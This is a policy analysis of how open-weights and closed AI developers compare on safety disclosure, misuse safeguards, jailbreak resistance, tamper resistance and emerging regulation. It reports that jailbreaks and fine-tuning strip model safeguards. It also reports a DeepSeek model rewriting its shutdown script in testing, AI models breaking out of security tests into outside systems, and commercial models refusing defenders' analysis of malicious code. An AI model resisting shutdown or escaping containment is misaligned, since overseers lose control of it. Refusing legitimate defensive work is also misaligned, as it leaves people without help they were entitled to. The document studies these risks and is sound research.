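Alibaba and Zhipu AI both failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous abilities and access for outside testers. Yet both earned a C- for current harms, one step below OpenAI and Google DeepMind. That category includes models' scores on safety benchmarks, where reviewers found Alibaba's performance stronger than expected. A thin safety report is therefore weak evidence that a model is unsafe.

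The grades also depend on what the institute chose to measure. Existential safety, meaning preparation for extreme risks from future systems, makes up a sixth of the overall score, and no company got above a D+ for it. Companies gain credit for answering the institute's survey, which four of the nine did not do. Another indicator is whether a company prevents fine-tuning from disabling its safeguards, which an open-weights developer can hardly guarantee. Reviewers chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice. Its evidence predates Mistral Large 4 and Muse Spark Open, so Mistral's failing grade doesn't reflect the high refusal rates that the company later reported.

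With different criteria, the order can reverse. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the website for the index by Wan and colleagues, open developers outscore closed ones in every broad area. The averages conceal a large split, however. IBM and AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, average 81 out of 100, while the better-known open developers, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, average only 30. The eight closed developers average about 35, so the open group's lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs. (The index classifies companies by their flagship models and counts Mistral as closed.)

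A company's customers may influence how much it discloses more than its way of releasing models does. The three highest scorers, IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, all sell mainly to businesses. This fits institutional theory, since business customers can ask for documents before they sign a contract. The case is slightly weaker because Amazon, which Wan and colleagues also classed as business-focused, scored in the middle.

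### Open and closed models from one company

Comparing two models from the same company removes some of these complications, because the developer has the same budget and is subject to the same national laws in both cases. This comparison is possible at OpenAI and Google, which release both open and closed models.

OpenAI and Google disclose more basic technical facts about their open models than about their flagships. Stanford CRFM gave both companies zero points for information about their flagship models, a category that includes size and architecture. Anyone who downloads gpt-oss or Gemma can find these details in the files, even if the model card omits them.

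OpenAI's documents on misuse differ depending on how it releases the model. It wrote a separate paper on what gpt-oss could do after hostile fine-tuning, which is the greatest worry once anyone can change the weights. That test matters less for a closed model because OpenAI can refuse to fine-tune it for a suspicious customer. Two of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged the risk testing for OpenAI's closed flagship to be the broadest of any company's.

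Google adapted its documents less. Its reports on Gemma 3 included a few sentences on selecting data for safety but did not cover the other four safeguards that Casper and colleagues looked for, including tests after tampering. Its Gemma model cards refer users to a list of prohibited uses. The institute's reviewers found documented tests for dangerous abilities and some outside testing of Google's closed flagship model, but its model card was less detailed than Anthropic's and OpenAI's.

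Something other than company policy must therefore shape what goes into a safety document. One possibility is the model's strength, since Google may have thought Gemma 3 too weak to be worth testing for the worst kinds of misuse. Casper and colleagues were looking for particular safeguards, while the institute's reviewers judged risk assessment as a whole, so the comparison can show that the documents covered different subjects but not which were more thorough.

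The surveys reveal much less about hallucination and sycophancy than about misuse. Tampering matters mainly because it makes misuse easier, and two of the three most common groups of terms in the Hugging Face cards concerned security and weapons. None of the 100 transparency indicators or the institute's 37 mentions hallucination or sycophancy. Wan and colleagues ask whether a developer discloses the risks it considered, so a developer that never considered sycophancy is not penalized for omitting it.

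The AI Safety Index comes closer because one of its benchmark sets measures honesty under pressure and how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. These results are only a small part of the grade for current harms, yet one reviewer linked sycophancy to some of the largest harms so far, including psychosis and suicide. A company could score well on either index even if its chatbot flattered users or invented court cases.

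### Changes since 2023

The Foundation Model Transparency Index has tracked disclosure since 2023. The average score rose from 37 that year to 58 in 2024, then fell to 41 in 2025, the latest edition. Scores rose in 2024 partly because the index asked developers to submit reports, which led many to publish information for the first time.

Companies reduced their disclosure by less than the later fall in the average score suggests. Wan and colleagues replaced many of the indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and the image company Midjourney, which scored 32, 26, 14 and 14. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop.

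Some companies did become less open. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training, but in 2025 it did not. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37. Mistral had also stopped preparing its own report, so the researchers collected the information themselves, which may have lowered its score. But Anthropic also stopped preparing one, and its score fell by only five points. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025.

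The companies have not become more alike in how much they disclose. In 2025, IBM scored 95 and the two lowest scorers got 14, a gap of 81 points. In 2023, the highest score was 54, so the gap was at most 54 points. The comparison is imperfect because the indicators changed, but IBM's score shows that a company could answer the tougher questions.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all belong to an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, cluster in the middle of the scores. Anthropic disclosed nearly everything that OpenAI did, and more. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little reason to aim for a high one. If so, a public ranking could make the leading companies more alike without making any of them very transparent.

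Overall, model cards and safety frameworks have spread further than checkable tests and firm commitments. The evidence is strongest for open models. Nearly all of them have a model card, but few have a published test that outsiders could check. The leading closed developers disclose more, but their safety frameworks show a similar gap between detail and commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the United States and Europe. Over the same period, all of them except xAI weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some made pausing depend on what their competitors did.

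## Misuse safeguards that stay on the developer's servers

When a developer publishes a model's weights, it can lose the means to follow its safety framework, even if it intends to. This loss matters most for misuse, because the user is trying to get around the safeguards. If a criminal wants help breaking into a hospital's network, for example, a developer that keeps its weights private can put half a dozen obstacles in the way, most of which depend on its control of the servers.

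### From refusal to withdrawal

Refusal training is the only one of these obstacles inside the model. The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests, so the refusals come with every copy of the weights, and a criminal who uses a downloaded model unaltered will still meet them. But they don't stop someone willing to alter the model. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any model's safeguards, and report that people have already altered thousands of open text models to remove them.

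Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that fine-tuning on harmless data can erode them. (Zhipu AI, or Z.ai, produced the framework with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety.) A hospital that adapts an open model to its medical records could therefore make the model less safe without realising it. The same can happen to closed models when developers let customers fine-tune them through a service, but those developers can watch what the customers do and turn them away.

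Filters run outside the model and screen both the user's request and the model's answer, so a criminal who tricks the model into answering may still not receive the answer. A developer can publish a guard model with the weights, and an honest company may use it in its product, but a criminal will leave it off. Watermarks, hidden signals that help others recognise AI-generated content, have the same weakness when a service adds them to a model's output, because someone running a private copy of the model can leave them out.

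A closed developer can use account checks to learn who is using its model, and can ask for proof of identity before it unlocks riskier abilities, but people who run a model on their own machine don't have to identify themselves. Running the largest open models takes expensive hardware and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced actors to pose most of the risk from them. People without such hardware can rent access from a hosting company, which may or may not check its customers.

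Monitoring can catch misuse that a filter on single requests misses. One question about a brand of hospital software looks innocent, but hundreds from the same account in one night look suspicious. When people run the model privately, the developer can't see these patterns or trace an attack back to its source. An open-weights developer may also never hear of a new attack method, whereas a closed developer that spots one can adjust its filters.

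Developers ban users by closing their accounts, but people who run open weights themselves don't need an account. An open-weights developer can forbid criminal use in its licence, but to enforce the licence it would have to identify the criminal without any customer records to search.

Developers can withdraw a model or an update as a last resort only if they haven't published the weights, as when OpenAI took back its GPT-4o update. Publishing weights also limits repairs. The nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A universal jailbreak is an input that defeats a model's safeguards on many kinds of request. xAI and Google can repair their models for every user at once, whereas a repair to an open model reaches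 only the people who choose to install it.

Until it releases the weights, though, an open-weights developer has the same control as a closed one. Casper and colleagues recommend releasing models in stages, so that the developer can watch for unexpected uses and change its plans. Zhipu AI took a small step in this direction in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company warned that GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Two weeks may be long enough to improve a model's refusals, but any filters or account checks that Zhipu AI added to its own service in that time would not have come with the download.

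### Tests with and without safeguards

Refusal training is nearly the only safeguard included when someone downloads a model, so it matters how thoroughly open-weights developers do it. SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave Zhipu AI's GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in areas of biology with both peaceful and harmful uses, and the model refused none of them. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it. The Next Web, relaying the results from TechCrunch, adds that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology ability.

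Publishing the weights did not cause this difference, because Zhipu AI could have trained GLM-5.2 to refuse such tasks before releasing it. It is also unclear how much of Claude's caution came from its training and how much from filters around it. Refusal is not always the better result, since a hospital's own security staff might have good reason to give a model the same tasks.

A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when someone tries to bypass its safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts and failed against safeguarded Claude models. The paper was written for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which has no model to sell, also reports in *How Far Behind the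 Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that safeguards barely hindered its hacking tests on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the DeepSeek model occasionally refused.

All these tests compare models from different companies, so they can't separate the effects of training from those of the service. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) comes closer because it covers a single model with and without guardrails, the safeguards that run around the model. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for the work, but it agreed the fee with Concordia AI in advance and had no power to change the findings.

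Concordia AI attacked the model with jailbreaks that adapted to its defences. Safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, depending on the type of risk. Guardrails improved the model's resistance by 18.2 to 47.3 points, with the largest gain in biology. The model was the same with and without the guardrails, so the improvement came from the service around it. Anyone who downloads the weights doesn't get this protection unless they build their own guardrails.

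The assessment also found a failure of control, which is a different danger from misuse. In 40% of the relevant cases, the model without guardrails rewrote a script meant to shut it down. With guardrails, it did so in 12%. Concordia AI advises caution about this result because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in this kind of test.

The misuse figures probably understate how much protection is lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. Concordia AI tested the model through an interface and did not alter the weights, whereas a skilled attacker could remove the refusals as well as the guardrails. Its comparison also omits any benefit from monitoring accounts over weeks and closing abusive ones. However, the model's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested, so an attacker who defeated its safeguards would have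 gained less.

### Safeguards that travel with the weights

Open-weights developers need safeguards that work when the model runs outside their servers. One approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data, which leaves much less dangerous knowledge in the model to recover. Refusal training teaches the model not to share that knowledge but leaves it in place, so someone who removes the refusals can get it.

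The best-known work on filtering training data is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), in which O'Brien and colleagues developed a filter for dangerous biology that takes little compute to run. Casper and colleagues cite it among the evidence that removing a whole scientific field from the data gives more durable protection than removing a narrow topic. In *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (2025), Bengio, Clare and colleagues consider filtering more robust against the misuse of open models than methods that try to remove knowledge after training.

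Mistakes in filtering can still be expensive, because a developer may not discover them until the end of a long training run and may then have to retrain the model from scratch. The filter must also work in every language that appears in the data. Even a perfect filter might not be enough, because models can sometimes work out facts that no single document contains. Researchers do not know whether larger models, which learn more from each document, need stricter filtering.

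Filtering also takes the knowledge away from everyone. A closed developer can leave virology in its model, answer a vaccine researcher whose identity it has checked, and refuse a stranger. An open-weights developer has to make one decision for all its users. Removing knowledge may be acceptable for the few parts of biology most useful to weapon makers. It is much less attractive for hacking, because a model that knows little about security flaws will be worse at helping programmers, and Bengio and colleagues point out that strong coding ability has high commercial value. Filtering therefore helps least with hacking, the misuse of GLM-5.3 that most worried Zhipu AI.

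A developer can instead train the finished model to resist later changes. One approach, called unlearning, tries to erase particular knowledge, but Bengio and colleagues report that further training on fewer than 100 examples can reverse the unlearning. Even the strongest methods of resisting tampering eventually fail, so Casper and colleagues think the realistic goal is to make tampering laborious.

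Making safeguards hard to remove would deter an attacker who has to do the work personally. But Tse and colleagues note that anyone who strips a model's safeguards can share the altered copy, and others can then download it without repeating the work. With a closed service, a criminal who finds a way around the safeguards can tell others about it, but the developer can still close it.

Since the safeguards may all fail, a developer can at least measure how dangerous its model would be without them before publishing it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, describes how OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. In July 2025, OpenAI delayed the release for additional safety tests. Its staff fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks under controlled conditions, then measured how dangerous it had become. They concluded that it was not "substantially" more dangerous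 than models already available, open or closed, and OpenAI released it. Hundreds of versions without guardrails have since appeared, which is the situation the test was meant to prepare for.

Such a test is useful because it assumes the attacker will succeed. But it doesn't make the model safer, and its result depends on how skilled the participating attackers were. OpenAI had to judge in 2025 what people using methods not yet invented might do with those weights years later.

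Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model against a shifting baseline, with no outside oversight. If every developer asks only whether its model is much more dangerous than those people can already download, a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing the test. The comparison still makes sense for a single release, since withholding a model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is freely available. A fixed limit on dangerous abilities would prevent the buildup, but it would also stop a developer from publishing a model that was no more dangerous than those already available.

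DeepSeek has since moved towards similar tests. A policy it published in December 2026 requires it to test models without their guardrails before releasing the weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### How long closed safeguards protect anyone

A closed developer's safeguards keep a dangerous ability away from criminals only until an open model has the same ability. AISI estimated in 2026 that open models match closed models' hacking ability after four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

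AISI made the estimate by finding closed models that performed about as well as the best open ones and comparing their release dates. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. AISI also had models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On this task, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the results don't show that either model could break into a well-guarded company.

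Other estimates are close. CAISI, the American government's centre for AI standards, also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the later GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the closed leaders on an index compiled by the research group Epoch AI. The lag may not keep shrinking. In April 2026, AISI saw some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had recorded, from the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it could not predict whether open models would make similar jumps. AISI tested only hacking, so the lag in biology could be quite different.

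Open models are also cheaper to use. At advertised prices, one long attack on a simulated network cost AISI about $85 with either Claude model, compared with an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both attackers and defenders can therefore afford many more attempts with open models.

Supporters of open weights emphasise their value to defenders. In the summer of 2026, an experimental OpenAI model broke out of a security test and got into Hugging Face's systems. Hall reports in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that Hugging Face first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but they refused to analyse some of the malicious code. It then turned to GLM-5.2, and the lack of refusals that had looked bad in SaferAI's test helped it investigate the attack.

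Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos thinks this overstates the benefit, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is faster than a hospital can adapt. The Hugging Face case doesn't settle the matter, because Hugging Face is an AI company with expert staff, and few hospitals could have set up GLM-5.2 in the middle of an attack. A closed developer could also have helped Hugging Face by giving it a less restricted model after verifying its identity. Some closed developers offer special access to people who study defence, though Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student at Cambridge, told Hall that academics who study attacks find it much harder to get.

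Researchers have a stronger case for needing the weights themselves. Some safety research examines what happens inside a model, which an ordinary commercial interface doesn't reveal. Part of AISI's work requires access to these internals, and Casper and colleagues say the release of DeepSeek R1 allowed independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Outsiders with the weights can also check what a developer says about its model. But these benefits don't require every model to be open, and researchers could do much of this work on models too weak to be dangerous.

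### What would remain if every developer wanted the same safeguards

If DeepSeek, Mistral and Zhipu AI wanted to prevent misuse as much as any closed developer does, and had the money to try, they could close a good part of the present gap. The evidence comes from how models behave before anyone alters them, when openness doesn't prevent them from refusing harmful requests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists scores on HarmBench, which tests how models handle harmful requests and has a top score of 1.

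| Model | Developer | Release | HarmBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | Closed | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | Closed | 0.92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | Open | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | Closed | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | Open | 0.47 |
| Grok-4 | xAI | Closed | 0.40 |

These models date from 2025 and all have successors, but the spread among the four closed models is wider than the gap between the closed and open averages. xAI could use every service-level safeguard and still came last, so having the means to prevent misuse evidently isn't enough.

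DeepSeek's record also suggests that effort matters. NIST (2025) found that the company's most secure model at the time answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American reference models. In November 2026, Concordia AI judged the August version of V4 Pro substantially safer than the April version and, with guardrails, at least as safe as comparable open models. The two organisations used different tests, so comparing their figures can't show how much DeepSeek improved, but it made progress between April and August while keeping its weights open.

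How much of the gap would remain depends on the user. For people who use an open model through its developer's own service, almost none of the gap has to remain, because DeepSeek can filter requests and close accounts on its servers just as OpenAI can. For people who download a model and leave it unaltered, better training could remove much of the gap, though their copies would still lack the protection that guardrails gave in Concordia AI's test. For an attacker who can alter the weights or find an altered copy, most of the gap is technical, because even a well-intentioned developer could not monitor or ban that person or take the model back. Filtering the training data would help against some biological misuse, but there is no comparable remedy for hacking.

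Identical rules would therefore not produce identical protection. Tse and colleagues propose that open-weights developers set stricter limits on dangerous abilities before release, since closed developers can rely on later safeguards to reduce some of the risk. A developer that follows this advice will sometimes have to withhold the weights of a model that a rival could safely sell through its own service. If it instead publishes the weights and copies the rival's promises to monitor and ban abusers, it can keep those promises only on its own servers.

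## Pressure from laws, courts and governments

Legal duties, like voluntary promises, are harder to fulfil once a model runs on other people's machines. The main rules for large developers are the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and China's regulations on generative AI. American officials have also issued orders and filed lawsuits without relying on an AI statute.

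### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. Each must document its models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Companies whose models may pose "systemic risk" must also evaluate those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists the systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights.

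Most of these duties concern misuse. A chatbot that flattered vulnerable users into harming themselves might count as harmful manipulation, but everyday sycophancy probably wouldn't, because they address harm on a large scale. The Act sets no limit on how often a model may invent facts.

A code of practice sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission promises signatories less paperwork and focuses its checks on whether they follow the code. By August 2025, when the duties began, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. DeepSeek and Alibaba didn't sign either. Mistral and Meta made opposite choices although both were known for open weights, so openness doesn't explain who signed.

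The Act places fewer requirements on developers of open models. A developer that publishes a model under a free and open-source licence doesn't have to provide technical documentation, but it still needs a copyright policy and a training summary. It loses this exemption if the model poses a systemic risk. Meta's Muse Spark Open probably doesn't qualify, because its licence requires large companies to sign a separate agreement.

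Enforcement began a year after the duties took effect. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and impose fines, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) explains. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. A Spanish blog post, TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), reports more than thirty recipients.

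OpenAI and Anthropic also had to answer for specific incidents. An OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had entered the systems of three outside organisations. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two companies volunteered documents, which the AI Office found insufficient, but that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents.

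In September, a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for such a threat to be made in connection with actual incidents. Two months later, the Commission was still asking questions, and an open letter described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* urges the EU to move on to evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves.

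### California and New York

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). It applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations (single additions or multiplications). Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a frontier safety framework. When they release a covered model, they must also summarise their tests for catastrophic risk and disclose how much outsiders took part. Smaller developers above the compute threshold must provide a simpler report, with details such as the release date and intended uses.

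The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage. It must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. An attack on a hospital may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal directs the model step by step. Harm from sycophancy and hallucination will nearly always fall outside it, because harm to many users in separate conversations isn't a single incident.

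SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It treats making a model available for copying or modification as deployment, so Meta would have to produce the same report for an open model as for a closed one if both crossed the threshold.

New York has largely copied California's law. Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amendments replaced much of its text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). One remaining difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services can write further rules as well as enforce the law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

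| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforceable from | 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Threshold for the heaviest duties | 10^25 operations | 10^26 operations and revenue above $500 million | Same as California |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in immediate danger |
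| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The American fines described in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* are small for the companies concerned. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of a developer large enough to face the full duties.

An earlier version of the RAISE Act also covered models made by distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, suggests that legislators added this clause because of DeepSeek's R1. They later dropped the clause, which could have covered cheap models built from expensive ones.

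### What the compute thresholds catch

Legislators use computing power as a proxy for danger partly because developers can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb is to multiply six by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the EU's threshold.

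Efficient models can stay well below these compute thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of California's. The AI Office can still designate such a model as a systemic risk. According to CSIS, California's legislators considered giving their attorney general a weaker version of this power but abandoned the idea.

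Co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, fell below the higher threshold of 10^26 operations (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). His figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, LessWrong, 2026), which SB 53 also counts, so it can be compared directly with the law's threshold.

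SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic despite the disclosure. The law covers any developer with at least one model above the threshold, and a commenter on the same forum thinks Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have crossed it. Anthropic would then have to publish a framework, but only models above the threshold would have to be covered by it or need a report at release. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would be exempt from both requirements. The EU's duties also apply to individual models, but its lower threshold probably covers many more of them.

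McCandlish said that relying on a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, and that Anthropic had recommended 10^25 since June. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that the lower threshold would burden smaller developers and said it was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Anthropic's figures suggest that this multiple is too large, at least for Anthropic. Sacks's concern about small companies is reasonable if a law uses compute alone, but California's revenue test already exempts them from the heaviest duties.

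Outsiders struggle to tell which developers the thresholds cover, because developers usually keep their compute figures secret. In May 2026 Epoch AI listed three models above 10^26 operations, all from xAI or OpenAI, and CSIS inferred that SB 53 would cover only those two companies in practice. If the guess about Mythos and Fable is right, CSIS's list should also include Anthropic.

OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed voluntary limits based on how well a model predicts text. This measure would track ability more closely, but Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code.

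### China's control of services

China's main regulation, the interim measures on generative AI services, has applied since August 2023 to companies that serve the public in mainland China. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. The content rules mainly target political material, but they also ban the promotion of terrorism and violence. Companies must also take steps to make their output more accurate and reliable. None of the other three regimes has such a general duty on hallucination.

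In December 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China proposed separate rules on human-like chatbots that come closer to addressing sycophancy. The draft would forbid companies to manipulate users emotionally and require them to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use. A person would have to take over if a user spoke of suicide. The rules address users' dependence on chatbots more than the truth of what chatbots say, so a chatbot could probably still praise a bad business plan.

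China's interim measures regulate services but mostly not downloads. DeepSeek must comply when it runs a chatbot for the Chinese public, but the measures exempt companies that develop models without offering them to the public in China. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, finds a degree of political discipline built into Chinese models at release, so downloaded models still reflect some of the state's demands.

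The Chinese government could also stop a company from publishing model weights. Webster infers from the continuing releases that officials do not yet consider the risk unacceptable, and thinks they have not decided how to balance openness against control.

### Orders and lawsuits

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for all customers late that evening (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, Anthropic said the government was concerned about a possible way round Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and described the problem as narrow. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this use of export law unprecedented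 and questioned whether that law lets the government decide who may use an AI system.

The export controls directive to Anthropic was severe, but it gave other developers little guidance on how to avoid a similar penalty. It concerned two models from one company, and the government did not publish its text, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

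Milder federal pressure has reached more companies. CSIS reports that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI have agreed to let CAISI test their models before release, and that a June executive order keeps such arrangements voluntary.

In December 2025, dozens of state attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, about "sycophantic and delusional outputs", asking for independent audits and tests before release. None of the 13 was a Chinese developer. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press, the October complaints allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes assisted suicide or failed to discourage it. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users and wants to work with the states.

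### Models on strangers' machines

An order like the Commerce Department's would have little effect on an open model, because existing copies would keep working. When Italy's data protection authority blocked DeepSeek's chatbot in January 2025, Italians could still download the model's weights.

Reporting duties are also weaker for open-weights models. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, but an open-weights developer may never learn of one. Evidence for lawsuits can also be harder to get. If a ChatGPT user is harmed, OpenAI may have the conversation on its servers, and a court can order the company to produce it. With a downloaded model, any record is held by whoever ran the copy. The injured person might do better to sue the company that built the app using the model, since that company chose the model and decided which guardrails to add.

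Governments have more leverage before a developer publishes the weights. They can demand tests and reports by the release date, or forbid the release. They can also fine a developer afterwards, but this works best if the developer has sales or assets in their territory, because a company that only gives weights away there has little to lose.

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have provided for the full shutdown of dangerous models and placed duties on the operators of computing clusters. CSIS found no shutdown duty in the newer bills from California, New York, Illinois or Michigan.

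### Common rules or common paperwork

Law probably makes developers more alike. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found four measures in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. Developers that follow these rules will produce similar documents. SB 53 also requires them to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", so they are legally obliged to keep track of what their rivals do.

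Industry practice also shaped the laws. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice. CSIS notes that bills stricter than industry practice failed, while modest ones became law. It attributes the similarity between European and American rules to people who worked on both. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, for instance, supported SB 1047 and then chaired a working group on the EU code. Some of what looks like coercive pressure may therefore come from laws that codify what companies and experts were already doing.

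Leading developers published fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, which is some evidence that the law forced them to. But average disclosure scores fell in 2025, the year the EU's duties began, although the scoring had changed. Some developers evidently did not comply with the duty to publish training summaries before anyone could enforce it. According to TIC's en la Web, some of the requests in 2026 were aimed at developers that had not published them.

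The effect of government pressure is clearer in Italy. Its competition authority opened an investigation in June 2025 into whether DeepSeek warned users adequately about hallucinations. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised clearer warnings, which are easier to secure than a more truthful model.

SB 53 gives some support to the view that such laws produce paperwork. The Act forbids a large developer from making materially false statements about compliance with its framework, which should narrow the gap between policy and practice. But it sets no minimum for what the framework must promise, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes a justification within 30days. A company that expects the state to enforce its promises has a reason to promise less. This could help explain why four leading developers softened their pledges to pause, though competition explains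 it at least as well.

Companies can also withdraw from a market. Meta's licence for Llama 4, released in 2025, denied the rights to use the model to individuals and companies based in the EU. For an open model, withdrawal is mostly a legal restriction, because the files still circulate.

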